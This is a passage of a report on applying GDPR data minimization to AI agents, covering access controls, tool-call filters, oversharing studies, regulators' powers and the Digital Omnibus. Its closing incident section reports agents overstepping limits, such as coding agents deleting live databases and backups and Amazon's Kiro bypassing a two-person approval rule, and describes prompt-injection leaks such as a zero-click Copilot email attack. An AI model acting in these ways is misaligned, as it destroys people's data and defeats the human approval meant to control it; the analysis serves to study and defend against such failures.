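| Order number, delivery status and price | To check the claim | None that works as well | Allow while the request is open |
| Earlier refund claims | To notice repeated claims | The number of claims in the past year | Allow only the number |
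| Date of birth | No reason found | Not needed | Block |
| Shared mailbox | To receive complaints | A web form for routine claims | Allow new messages and delete copies after 30 days |

*From Rights to Runtime* recommends that the company keep a similar record of the approved tools that receive data. This register lists what each tool does, which fields it receives, where it operates, how long it keeps data and how people can exercise their rights there. If the company numbers each version of the register, as it would with software code, it can later prove which rules applied on a given day.

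Many agents have fewer controls than Muse or Dots. Lahjouji and Colaco cite a review of data-science agents which found that the great majority had no explicit trust or safety mechanisms. A company that deploys such an agent would have to add its own controls.

### Access that depends on the purpose

The idea of enforcing purpose limitation in software is older than AI agents. In 2002, IBM researchers proposed Hippocratic databases, named after the doctors' oath. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, this was the first proposal to build data minimization and purpose limitation into the data system. Their design attached purposes and consent to the data and enforced them whenever someone requested access.

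Purpose-based access control developed this idea further. It works in three steps:

1. The company labels its data with the purposes for which it collected them. A label may cover a column, a row or a whole document.
2. Each request for data includes a purpose as well as the identity of whoever is asking.
3. The system compares the two purposes and releases only the data that match.

Most companies are more familiar with role-based access control, which assigns permissions to roles such as "customer service", than with purpose-based control. Under role-based control, a retailer's agent would see the same records whether it was paying a refund or drafting a promotional email. Under purpose-based control, it could open a customer's purchase history for the refund but not for the email.

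The method fails if the agent can state its own purpose. An agent manipulated by a hostile email could claim to be handling a refund and receive whatever data refunds require. The retailer should have its ticketing system set the purpose when a customer opens a case, and its database reject requests that state any other purpose for that case.

Purpose-based control also works better for databases than for the other places where agents find data. Lahjouji and Colaco note that files usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it. Mailboxes have much the same problem, because a single message may concern a refund, an illness and a wedding.

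The limits block fewer tasks when the company has anticipated what its agent needs. If the retailer's agent had only six fields for refunds, the 30 unusual requests a day (6% of the total) would go to an employee or need a second, broader label.

### Labels that follow the data

Purpose-based control applies only when data is accessed. Once the retailer's agent has legitimately opened a record, the database cannot stop it from copying the customer's address into an email to somebody else.

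Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, and the label follows the data wherever the agent uses it. Suppose a retailer labels an address "customer and carrier only". When the agent puts the address into a draft email, the draft inherits the label. Before the email is sent, ordinary software compares the label with the recipient and blocks the message to anyone else. If the agent combines two customers' addresses in one message, both labels apply, so only the carrier may receive it. Sticky policies extend this method to other organizations by attaching conditions of use that travel with the data.

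These labels can prevent a leak even when a prompt injection has fooled the model, because the final check does not depend on the model's judgment. In Lahjouji and Colaco's comparison, information-flow control is the only mechanism that covers both of the least-protected risks: leaks that arise when an agent combines pieces of data that are harmless separately, and inferences that someone can draw from several sessions together. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced mechanism.

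The labels are hard to apply precisely to what a language model writes. The model reads all its material as one text, so software cannot easily tell which source influenced a particular sentence. The cautious solution is to put every label from that material on everything the model writes afterward. The retailer's system might then block a harmless reply about opening hours because the agent had looked at an order earlier in the session.

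Li and Xu (2026) further object in *ToolMinimize* that the systems of this kind they discuss mark data only as tainted or clean, and so treat an email address the same as a cancer diagnosis. These systems also allow or refuse each transfer as a whole, so the agent fails at its task if one unnecessary detail causes a refusal.

### Filters on outgoing data

Companies can also remove the unneeded detail and let the rest through. *From Rights to Runtime* describes a gate that examines every tool call before any data leave the company. The gate checks that the use is compatible with the declared purpose, that the fields are necessary for that purpose, and that the destination and the region where it operates are permitted.

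In the paper's example, an AI travel agent tries to call a hotel's booking service. The company's policy lets the agent send the city, dates and room type to hotels in the EU. If the agent adds a passport number, the gate removes it and makes the call. If the agent includes a field that the policy does not mention, the gate blocks the call and records why. It also blocks any call that no rule covers.

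That last rule is safe but can interrupt a lot of work. If the gate breaks down, the company has to choose between stopping every call and letting violations through. *From Rights to Runtime* suggests that companies first run the gate without blocking anything, then apply it to a small part of the traffic, and turn it on fully only when it rarely blocks legitimate calls. The checks also take time, although the gate can reuse recent decisions.

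The example gate checks the names of fields but not their contents. If an agent entered the room type as "quiet double, guest is recovering from surgery", the gate would let the health information through.

### How much agents overshare

Li and Xu measured how often agents send a tool more information than it needs. They wrote 20 everyday requests that contain personal information, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office, and marked in advance which details each tool required. They gave each request to three language models twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with explicit instructions and examples on minimizing sensitive data, for 120 runs in total.

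| Model | Calls with unnecessary sensitive data, ordinary instructions | With privacy instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

When asked to email a manager for a day off, all three models told the manager about the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs". Five kinds of request, including searches about addiction and directions from home to a rehabilitation clinic, led to oversharing regardless of the instructions. The data in such requests is hard to minimize because the sensitive detail is often what the user is asking about.

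The models date from 2024 and are much weaker than those that run current agents, so these percentages may not apply to Muse or Dots. The percentages also come from only 20 requests, chosen because they contain personal information, so they do not show how often agents overshare in general use. The effect of the instructions is more informative, because GPT-4o, which responded best to them, still overshared in more than a third of its calls. A company that only told its agent to share as little as possible would have weak evidence of data minimization.

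Li and Xu report similar results from other tests. AgentDAM, a 2025 test of web-browsing agents, found them prone to using sensitive data unnecessarily. TOP-Bench found an average leakage rate of 90% when agents combined several tools, and AgentLeak measured 69% exposure in systems of several agents. These percentages measure different things, so they do not show that combining tools is riskier than combining agents.

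### Rewriting a tool call

ToolMinimize, Li and Xu's own filter, sits between an agent and its tools. It handles each call in four stages:

1. It searches the call for sensitive items, including indirect ones such as the name of a specialist hospital.
2. It calculates the call's privacy cost.
3. It works out which fields the tool needs.
4. It removes the unnecessary items, makes them less precise, shortens them or replaces them with dummy values.

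To calculate the privacy cost, ToolMinimize multiplies three numbers for each item and adds up the results:

Privacy cost = Σ (S × E × N)

S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 for details that hint at something private to 4 for health data, financial data and direct identifiers. E is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company without a data processing agreement. N is 0 if the tool needs the field and 1 if it does not, so necessary data add nothing to the total.

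Suppose a user asks about the weather near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. Her agent would send an outside weather service the hospital's name and full address. The name scores 4, the street 3 and the postcode 3, for a total of 10. ToolMinimize replaces both the name and address with "New York, NY", which lowers the score to 0 and still lets the weather service supply a forecast.

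Li and Xu then ran 90 longer scenarios through GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, which made 307 tool calls. ToolMinimize reduced the privacy cost by 90.0% for GPT-4o, 92.0% for Claude and 81.2% for Llama. The basic version usually takes less than two milliseconds per call, too little for the user to notice.

These reductions cover only the data that ToolMinimize detects, and anything it misses goes to the tool unchanged. In its fastest configuration, it recognized 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Adding name-recognition software raised this to 73.9%.

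ToolMinimize also limits only what an agent sends. The retailer's agent could still open all six million fields in the customer database, so the filter would not make that access lawful. Li and Xu exclude prompt injection from their threat model.

### What each limit costs in completed tasks

In a separate comparison, Li and Xu tested several methods on 60 of their scenarios, using simulated model behavior. They counted a scenario as successful if the agent's calls still had a valid format and contained every field the tool required.

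| Method | Average privacy cost remaining | Scenarios with usable calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| No protection | 11.68 | 100% |
| Most effective privacy instructions | 6.71 | 100% |
| Standard detection of personal identifiers | 4.29 | 100% |
| Blocking calls that contain health or financial data | 3.97 | 37% |
| Blocking calls that contain any highly sensitive data | 0.47 | 3% |
| ToolMinimize | 0.59 | 100% |

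Blocking looks almost useless here partly because 97% of the scenarios contain highly sensitive data. It would prevent far fewer tasks for an agent that mostly orders office supplies. But the result is plausible for a medical or financial assistant, and it shows why rewriting a call is usually better than refusing it.

ToolMinimize's perfect score is also misleading, because a valid call can still fail to do what the user wanted. When Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios against mock services, 16 gave equivalent results. The four failures were all map requests in which the filter had removed the address that the user needed directions to. On 50 outside scenarios that Li and Xu had not tailored to the filter, only 60% of the rewritten calls kept everything the scenarios defined as necessary. ToolMinimize also changed two of 20 harmless requests.

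These failures also matter under the necessity test, which does not require a controller to adopt a less effective method. A company could therefore lawfully exempt its map tool from a filter that removes destinations, but it could not use this reason to exempt its weather tool, which works equally well with the name of a city.

Permissions and approvals also have drawbacks, though the companies' pages describe them in different terms. If Clara lets Muse read her mail but not send it, the agent cannot finish any task that ends with a reply. If she has to approve each message, the agent must wait for her to check her phone before it can finish.

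Nobody has yet measured these drawbacks for a complete agent. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across its databases, files, tools and memory under a single privacy policy, and they consider this the field's most serious gap. A company can test its tool-call filter and its database permissions separately, but those tests won't show whether the agent saves to memory data that the filter would have removed.

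### Who decides what is necessary

Software can enforce a limit only after someone has defined it. For ToolMinimize, the developer of each tool would ideally declare the minimum data the tool needs, which Li and Xu estimate takes 5 to 15 minutes per tool. They tested the filter on the specifications of 25 real services, including Shopify and Zoom. None of the specifications contained such a declaration, so ToolMinimize treated required fields as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary, with some added rules for common kinds of tools. It still reduced the privacy cost by 79.0%.

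However, whether a field is required doesn't reliably show what data is necessary. The weather service requires a location, but not a street address. A map service may require a street address, and without a declaration the filter could remove it.

Relying on declarations also lets the company that receives the data influence what is sent. A weather service that sells location profiles would benefit from declaring that it needs exact addresses. ToolMinimize flags a tool as suspicious if it declares every field necessary, but a dishonest developer could avoid the flag by declaring all but one unimportant field necessary. In its *Security & Privacy* guidance, OpenAI similarly relies on plugin developers' restraint, telling them to request only the access they need and include only the data required for the current prompt.

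Li and Xu also tried letting a language model judge necessity. Their basic filter leaves the body of an email alone because the email tool needs a body. In an extended version, GPT-4o removed sensitive items from the text if they were not essential to the user's task. This eliminated the measured privacy cost in all 14 email calls of one test and took about 800 milliseconds per call. If an outside company runs this model, that company also receives the sensitive text, and the controller has to justify the disclosure.

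The model's judgment may also differ from the user's. Clara might want her manager to know about her anxiety, because she hopes for a lighter workload as well as a day off. Li and Xu acknowledge that ToolMinimize decides without consulting the user, and they suggest letting users preview the changes. The filter can already ask for confirmation in doubtful cases. But Clara should not have the only say when the detail concerns Ines. Under contextual integrity, a theory Lahjouji and Colaco describe, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting and the roles of the sender and recipient. Researchers have tried to collect such norms from the public and turn them into rules that software can check.

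Engineers also have to decide whether to start from privacy or from performance. In most production systems, according to Lahjouji and Colaco, the company first limits how much privacy it will give up, then gets the best result it can within that limit. The alternative is to set the required performance first and reveal as little as possible to achieve it. This is closer to the Court of Justice's necessity test, but it lets a company justify using more data by setting a higher standard of performance. The retailer would therefore have to explain why its agent needs to settle 99% of claims without help when 94% would be enough.

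The controller is legally responsible for making and defending that choice. A retailer could not avoid this responsibility by relying on a tool developer's declaration or a language model's judgment, just as the Barreiro hospital could not avoid it by blaming the ministry that supplied its system. The retailer could use either the declaration or the judgment as evidence that the data were necessary, but only after checking it.

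## Supervision, enforcement and changes to the law

The retailer decides how much data its agent needs, but a supervisory authority can review and overrule that decision. The authority can investigate on its own initiative, even if no data has leaked, and Article 58 of the GDPR lets it demand information, carry out audits and get access to the retailer's premises.

### What an authority can do

Article 58 gives every authority in the EU the same range of measures. An authority can advise a company, for example when the company consults it about a high risk under Article 36. It can warn a company that planned processing is likely to break the law, and reprimand one that has already broken it. It can order changes, specifying how and by when the company must make them, and it can temporarily restrict processing or ban it. It can impose a fine in addition to an order or ban, or instead of one.

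For agents, an order may achieve more than a fine. If an authority found that one hostile email could make the retailer's agent send out any of its 200,000 customer records, a fine would punish the retailer without changing the agent. An order could require the retailer to give the agent access to a customer's fields only while her request is open, or stop the agent from sending mail without approval until the retailer has fixed the weakness. An authority can restrict a combination of data access and external actions that breaches Article 5, 25 or 32. The measure must be proportionate, and the retailer can challenge it in court.

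A company that offers an agent across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main European establishment. The lead authority prepares the decision, the other authorities concerned can object, and the European Data Protection Board settles any remaining disputes. In urgent cases another authority can act alone, but only on its own territory and for no more than three months. Spain's AEPD, for example, could restrict an agent in Spain in an urgent case even if Ireland's authority was leading the case.

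### How large a fine can be

Article 83 sets two maximum fines for companies. The lower is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, and the upper is €20 million or 4%, whichever is greater in each case. The fixed amounts apply to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a retailer with a turnover of €60 million could be fined up to €20 million, a third of its annual sales. A technology company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €4 billion.

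The maximum depends on which provision the company has breached:

| Possible breach by the retailer | Provision | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Uses complaints for an incompatible purpose | Article 5(1)(b) | €20 million or 4% |
| Gives the agent data the purpose does not need | Article 5(1)(c) | €20 million or 4% |
| Lets the agent make significant decisions without meeting an exception | Article 22 | €20 million or 4% |
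| Sets defaults that open too much data | Article 25 | €10 million or 2% |
| Fails to match security to the risk | Article 32 | €10 million or 2% |
| Skips a required impact assessment | Article 35 | €10 million or 2% |
| Disobeys an authority's order | Article 58(2) | €20 million or 4% |

The same fault can fall under both maximum fines. If the retailer gives its agent standing access to all six million fields, the authority could treat this as a breach of data minimization or of the duty to set narrow defaults. Poor security can breach both Article 5(1)(f) and Article 32. When linked processing breaches several provisions, the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious breach.

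The higher maximum is only a limit, though a company might object that the lower maximum is meaningless because the principles in Article 5 are broad enough for an authority to invoke one almost every time. To set the amount, the authority has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate or negligent, what kinds of data it concerned, and how far the company had built data protection and security into its systems. A retailer that had tested its agent and limited its access would therefore have grounds for a smaller fine.

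Actual fines can be far below the limit. Portugal's authority fined the Barreiro hospital €150,000, less than 1% of €20 million, for giving too many users access to patient files. This amount is a poor guide to what a global technology company would pay, because Article 83 requires every fine to deter, and €150,000 would not deter such a company.

### Supervision before a product is launched

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies, does some of its work before any violation has occurred. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how it supervised AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Companies take part voluntarily while they are still designing a product, and a unit that specializes in multinational technology companies tries to identify serious risks before the product launches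 in Europe. The Commission compares this to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop products under a regulator's supervision.

This work, which is separate from the authority's formal inquiries and complaint handling, aims to build data protection into the design from the start, as Article 25 requires. The authority makes recommendations to the companies, and its observations on AI cover subjects including data minimization, legal bases, the right to object and automated decisions. It reports that such contacts about AI have increased significantly, partly because of the rapid development of generative AI. According to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026), the authority expects more cases that involve agents.

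Early supervision suits agents because the most useful safeguards are design choices. A company can easily split its agent in two, or leave an archive unindexed, before customers depend on the product. After launch, the same changes may disable features that people have paid for. However, participation in early supervision is voluntary, and the public sees little of it. A competitor cannot look up how much mailbox access the authority found acceptable, whereas a published decision would give reasons that others could follow or dispute.

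### The Irish statement of 4 December 2026

The authority's recent talks with technology companies about agents had a similar effect, because they changed the companies' plans in advance. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) reports the results without naming any company. The authority had identified "a number of critical data protection concerns" and raised them with the companies.

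The authority's main concern is private communications. It warns that an agent connected to a user's email or direct messages gains access "on an unprecedented scale" to what may be some of the most private data about a person. The agent also gains access to the data of people who write to the user and probably do not know the agent exists.

Several of the companies had planned to train their AI models on data that an agent or similar tool extracted from private messages, but they have now given the authority clear commitments not to. The authority considers that such training seriously intrudes on the privacy of users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. It intends to ensure that the companies keep these commitments and to take further regulatory action if necessary.

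The authority is also concerned about agents connected to apps that may hold special category data, such as health data. It told the companies that they may not train models on such data unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and several also made commitments on this. Its talks with the companies continue. It reminds people that they have a right to opt out of training and encourages them to read the companies' policies.

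The authority limits its statement to the use of personal data for training. Together with other European authorities, it will continue to examine training and other possible problems with agents.

The companies that made these commitments will therefore not reuse messages like those from Clara's sister Ines to train models, but their agents can still read as many messages as before.

The authority does not discuss agents that send messages, buy things or make payments, so no one can cite its statement as approving or banning an agent that reads 40,000 messages and answers them unsupervised. A critic can still argue that people who do not know about an agent are affected as soon as it reads their messages, whether or not anyone trains a model on the messages. The authority raised that concern about access itself, so it may well take it up in later work.

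A commitment is also weaker than an order. A company that disobeys an order risks the higher fine for that alone, but if it breaks a commitment, the authority still has to establish a breach of the GDPR. In this case the authority has already published its legal view, so it should be able to act faster, though a court could disagree with that view. The commitments bind only the companies that made them.

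### Has any authority ruled against an agent?

Authorities have so far dealt with agents mainly through guidance, warnings and negotiation. The AEPD, the ICO and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner have published advice, the Dutch authority has issued a warning, and the Irish authority has obtained commitments. None of these actions is a ruling that a particular agent had access to too much data.

Companies do not appear to have a leading decision on agents to follow, though national authorities decide many cases and a small ruling may have attracted little attention. The closest precedents still concern people and ordinary software, as in the Barreiro case.

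The lack of a leading decision is weak evidence that authorities consider these agents lawful. Meta and OpenAI launched their personal agents only in September 2026, and data protection cases take years. In both *Digi* and the Bulgarian tax agency case, more than four years passed between the incident and the judgment of the EU's highest court.

### The European Data Protection Board

Guidance from the Board would carry more weight than the AEPD's, because the Board represents all the national authorities. Its recent work on AI mostly concerns how companies build models. Its December 2024 opinion deals with personal data in AI models. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the Board adopted for public consultation on 7 July, cover only private organizations that collect data from the internet to train generative AI.

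Some of the scraping advice could still help a company whose agent searches the web. The Board suggests that controllers comply with data minimization by defining precise criteria before they collect anything, filtering out certain categories of data, and excluding websites whose structure means they contain such data. A company could give an agent that researches market sentiment a list of excluded sites, including patients' forums. That would partly answer the objection that nobody knows in advance where an agent will look. This approach would be harder to apply to a mailbox, where any sender can mention an illness.

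The EDPB has also worked with the European Commission on guidelines about how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. The EDPB planned to publish them in 2026, according to *Clarity in action*, its annual report for 2025. The guidelines could help a company that has to assess an agent under both laws, but they might not settle how much data the agent may access.

The Council of Europe, a human rights body that is not part of the EU, has drafted privacy guidelines that cover agents and chatbots' memory. It planned to adopt them in November 2026, according to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026).

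### What the Digital Omnibus would change

Any future ruling might have to apply different rules, because the Commission proposed amending the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the package's official documents. A part that postponed deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the GDPR amendments have not become law.

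The most important amendment for AI is a new article, which the Commission numbered 88c and the member states call 88bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the version that the member states agreed on in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. It would let companies process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Many companies already rely on legitimate interests to train models, but lawyers disagree about whether the law allows it.

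Because the article covers operation as well as development, it would apply to an agent in use. The retailer would gain little, since it can already rely on its contract with the customer to handle a refund. The company behind Clara's agent would benefit more. It needs a legal basis for processing messages from 1,500 people who have no contract with it, and the new article would strengthen its claim to a legitimate interest.

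The principles in Article 5 would still apply, so the retailer could not open 30 fields when six were enough. As described, the new article would make it easier to justify running an agent, but it would not settle how much the agent may read or whether it may also act.

The Council's exception is narrower for special category data, which may be in training data only if the company did not collect them on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, prevent them from appearing in the system's output or reaching third parties. Cornelißen describes this as a rule about training data, so it probably would not cover an agent that reads about Ines's chemotherapy while sorting Clara's mail.

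Two other changes could affect agents:

- **Pseudonymized data**, in which a code replaces a person's name, would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the person. If the retailer's agent sent an outside service only coded order numbers, the service might fall outside the GDPR. A processor working for the retailer would remain covered.
- **Data breaches** would have to be reported to the authority only if they were likely to cause a high risk, and within 96 hours instead of 72. At present a company must report a breach unless it is unlikely to cause any risk.

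The change to breach reports could make agents harder to supervise. Suppose the retailer's agent sends one customer's address and order history to another customer with the same name. Today the retailer would probably have to report this. Under the Council's text it might not have to, because the risk to the first customer is real but may not be high. An authority would still hear about serious leaks, but much less about the small, repeated errors that show an agent is unreliable.

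The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data. An early Council draft dropped that change, which EDRi welcomed, and the Council's agreed position keeps the existing definition.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters argue that the package would reduce costs without lowering standards. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes Thomas Byrne, a minister from Ireland, which held the Council's rotating presidency when the member states reached agreement. Byrne expects the changes to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". For companies that run agents, the strongest argument is legal certainty, because they would no longer have to guess whether an authority accepts operating AI as a legitimate interest.

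In *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), the privacy group noyb, founded by Maximilian Schrems, argues that under the plan the commercial interests of AI companies would automatically outweigh people's rights. The rule would extend to people who have never been customers of an AI company and to chats written decades ago. The group also expects large American companies to gain most, because few European companies have as much data or capital.

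Noyb and Cornelißen disagree about how much protection would remain. In Cornelißen's reading, a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, because Article 6(1)(f), the provision on legitimate interests, requires it. This seems the better reading if the final text refers to that provision, but noyb's fear has some basis. The Board sets three conditions for relying on legitimate interests: the interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. A law that names AI as a legitimate interest would go far toward settling the first condition, and companies would surely cite it when arguing about the third.

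They also differ on the right to object. Noyb dismisses the Council's reference to this right as empty, since the right would apply anyway. Cornelißen reports that the right would cover all processing by AI, whatever the legal basis. That would extend the right, because Article 21 does not currently let a customer object to processing that rests on a contract. A customer of the retailer might then be able to insist that an employee, rather than the agent, handle her refund. Ines would gain little in practice, because she does not know the agent exists and so cannot object to it.

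The amendment could also weaken the Irish authority's position on private messages, because a company might argue that the new article permits training on them. The authority could answer that people who write to a friend do not expect their messages to be used for training, so their interests still outweigh the company's.

Trade union organizations, as well as privacy campaigners, have criticized the proposed changes. In ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the European teachers' unions urged member states to reject the September draft because it would let technology companies train AI on data about students and teachers. The European Trade Union Institute concluded in a study that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights, according to netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

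Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector opposed letting organizations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The result is notable because their employers might benefit from the change. But the sample is small, and the comparison with consent may be misleading because the GDPR already allows processing on five other legal bases.

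Some business groups have the opposite complaint. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation, argues in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council has retreated from simplifying the GDPR. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes an earlier Council draft for moving much of the reform out of the binding text and into explanatory passages and guidance from the Board. The article argues that new wording will achieve little unless enforcement also changes. That criticism has some force for agents, because a company would still depend on how authorities interpreted "necessary".

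### Where the proposal stands

Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the member states had rejected the new article, although the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor had supported the idea in February if it came with safeguards. Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026) reported that a Council draft of 21 May restored the language on legitimate interests.

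*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position the Council adopted in October, but Noyb describes Germany as a supporter. The accounts may be partly compatible, because Germany had submitted its own proposal to loosen the rules for AI, and its reported objections concerned trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

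The Council can negotiate a final text only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Rudl expected that to happen in February 2027. But on 7 December 2026 Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a split within the European People's Party, its largest group, so February looks optimistic. A company that launches an agent in the meantime has to comply with the current GDPR.

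## Which agent risks data minimization reduces and which it leaves

An agent cannot leak a record that it cannot open, whether an attacker has hijacked it, it has made a mistake, or it is pursuing a goal its owner never intended (which the AEPD calls misalignment). A company can therefore limit an agent's access without first working out how the agent is likely to fail.

If the retailer's agent can open records only for the 500 customers whose requests it is handling that day, an attacker who hijacks it can expose at most 500 customers instead of 200,000. The limit does not reduce the number of attacks. It does make the agent less likely to confuse two customers with the same name, because both would need to have requests open that day. And if the agent came to treat keeping refunds low as its goal, it could not search years of purchases for reasons to refuse them.

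### What has gone wrong so far

Reports of agent failures are often inaccurate. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026, checked each against the most detailed source they could find, and corrected 76. Two others conflicted with their sources. One was a story that an agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

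In 72 of the incidents that qualified for the study, an agent's action caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. Of these, 62 involved no attacker, and only two were prompt injections. The most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases, compared with ten of disclosure. Typically the agent acted on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy, or took a drastic step that a company would normally have a person confirm.

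These figures suggest that limits on reading data address only a minority of the harm. The figures probably understate leaks, however, because a company notices at once when its database is gone, while a leak may go unnoticed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) warns that its catalog of 487 records cannot show how often agents fail. Of those records, 285 come from researchers who reported or demonstrated a weakness, and only five of the 285 involved actual harm.

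Most of the companies in the best-known incidents are American, and the GDPR may not have covered the data. Its rules can still serve as a test of what data minimization would have prevented.

### A leak through a workplace assistant

In June 2025, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's mail and documents, send data to an outsider. The user did not have to click anything. Kumar and colleagues class this as a demonstration because nobody has documented harm to a customer.

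Data minimization would have made such a leak smaller without preventing it. An assistant that answers an employee's questions about her work needs much of her mail and many of her files. It probably does not need the personnel records that a colleague once shared with her by mistake, or a folder from a department she left years ago. The duty of security in Article 32 addresses the remaining risk.

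Agents have also leaked material without an attacker. In one case, coding agents used employees' accounts to publish internal screenshots in public code repositories. If the screenshots showed real customers, data minimization would have helped, because invented customer data works just as well for testing a screen. The GDPR would not have applied if they showed only an unreleased product.

### Two deleted databases

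In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a network for software founders. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to the report that Wang, Alam and colleagues tested, the agent did its development work in the same database that the live site used.

Researchers rebuilt the incident offline with 1,206 invented records of executives. The agent's task was to repair a search function, and running the ordinary tests on the repair erased the records. Five current models did this in about half of the sessions. In a second version, the tests used a temporary database, and the records survived all 15 sessions. This is unsurprising, because the researchers designed that version so that even a reckless agent could do no harm. The first result matters more because it shows that newer models still make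 the mistake when they can reach live data.

Data minimization would probably have removed this access. Records of named executives are personal data, and a developer can usually repair a search function using invented records. In *Digi*, the EU's highest court accepted that a company may test with real customer data to fix errors, but it was deciding whether testing was compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, not whether every developer needs the live database. Article 32 would also have applied, because it covers accidental destruction.

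The case of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, is harder to classify. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent doing a routine task in a test environment deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The founder said the agent had misused a credential with very broad permissions. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the database held months of consumer data and that the founder also blamed the company's infrastructure provider. The provider later recovered the data.

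The agent did not have to read any customer records to delete PocketOS's data. Erasure counts as processing under the GDPR, so a regulator could argue that a task in a test environment does not require power over live customer data. But Article 32 applies more directly, because it expressly mentions the ability to restore personal data after an incident. A backup that is deleted along with the original does not provide that ability. PocketOS needed another copy that the agent could not reach, which would have meant holding more data.

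### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

In late October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's account. The attackers spent months getting into employees' computers. On 20 October they used one of those computers and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two of the exchange's wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty several wallets. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

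Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the only new part of the hack was the use of the victim's own AI. He called the other steps conventional, including an overly broad permission to deploy software.

Data minimization would hardly have helped. The attackers wanted control of computers and then money, neither of which is personal data. The information they had gathered about one engineer's duties and colleagues is personal data, but engineers need to know whom they work with. Article 32 would protect any customer or employee data on the computers, but not the exchange's coins.

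Least privilege fits the case much better, since it would have limited what the AI tool and each credential could do. Binance mostly responded with measures of this kind. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. In the EU, the rules on financial firms' computer security, which also cover authorized crypto services, would be a more natural basis for such measures than the GDPR.

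### Risks covered and not covered

| Risk | Effect of data minimization | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks records its task did not need | Removes the risk if the company enforces the limit | Narrow defaults under Article 25 |
| The agent leaks records its task did need | Little | Limits on recipients, under Article 32 |
| The agent confuses two people | Leaves fewer people to confuse | A check before it sends or pays |
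| The agent destroys live data during a test | Removes the risk if invented data would do | Separate backups, under Article 32 |
| The agent makes an excessive or fraudulent payment | None | Least privilege and approval |
| The agent damages code or infrastructure | None, unless personal data are involved | Least privilege and approval |
| The agent breaks into a system nobody gave it access to | Limits only what the victim has stored | Isolation of the agent |
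| A private person's own agent causes harm | Probably none, because the GDPR does not apply | The user's own settings |

The second row will matter more as agents take on broader jobs, because minimization removes less data when a job requires more of it. An agent that only traces parcels needs very little data, so strict minimization removes most of what it could leak, but an agent that answers all of Clara's mail has to read all of it. Agents with the broadest jobs also usually have the most freedom to act.

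Harm to infrastructure can spread widely without involving any personal data. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent. Limiting the personal data Kiro could read would not have prevented the outage.

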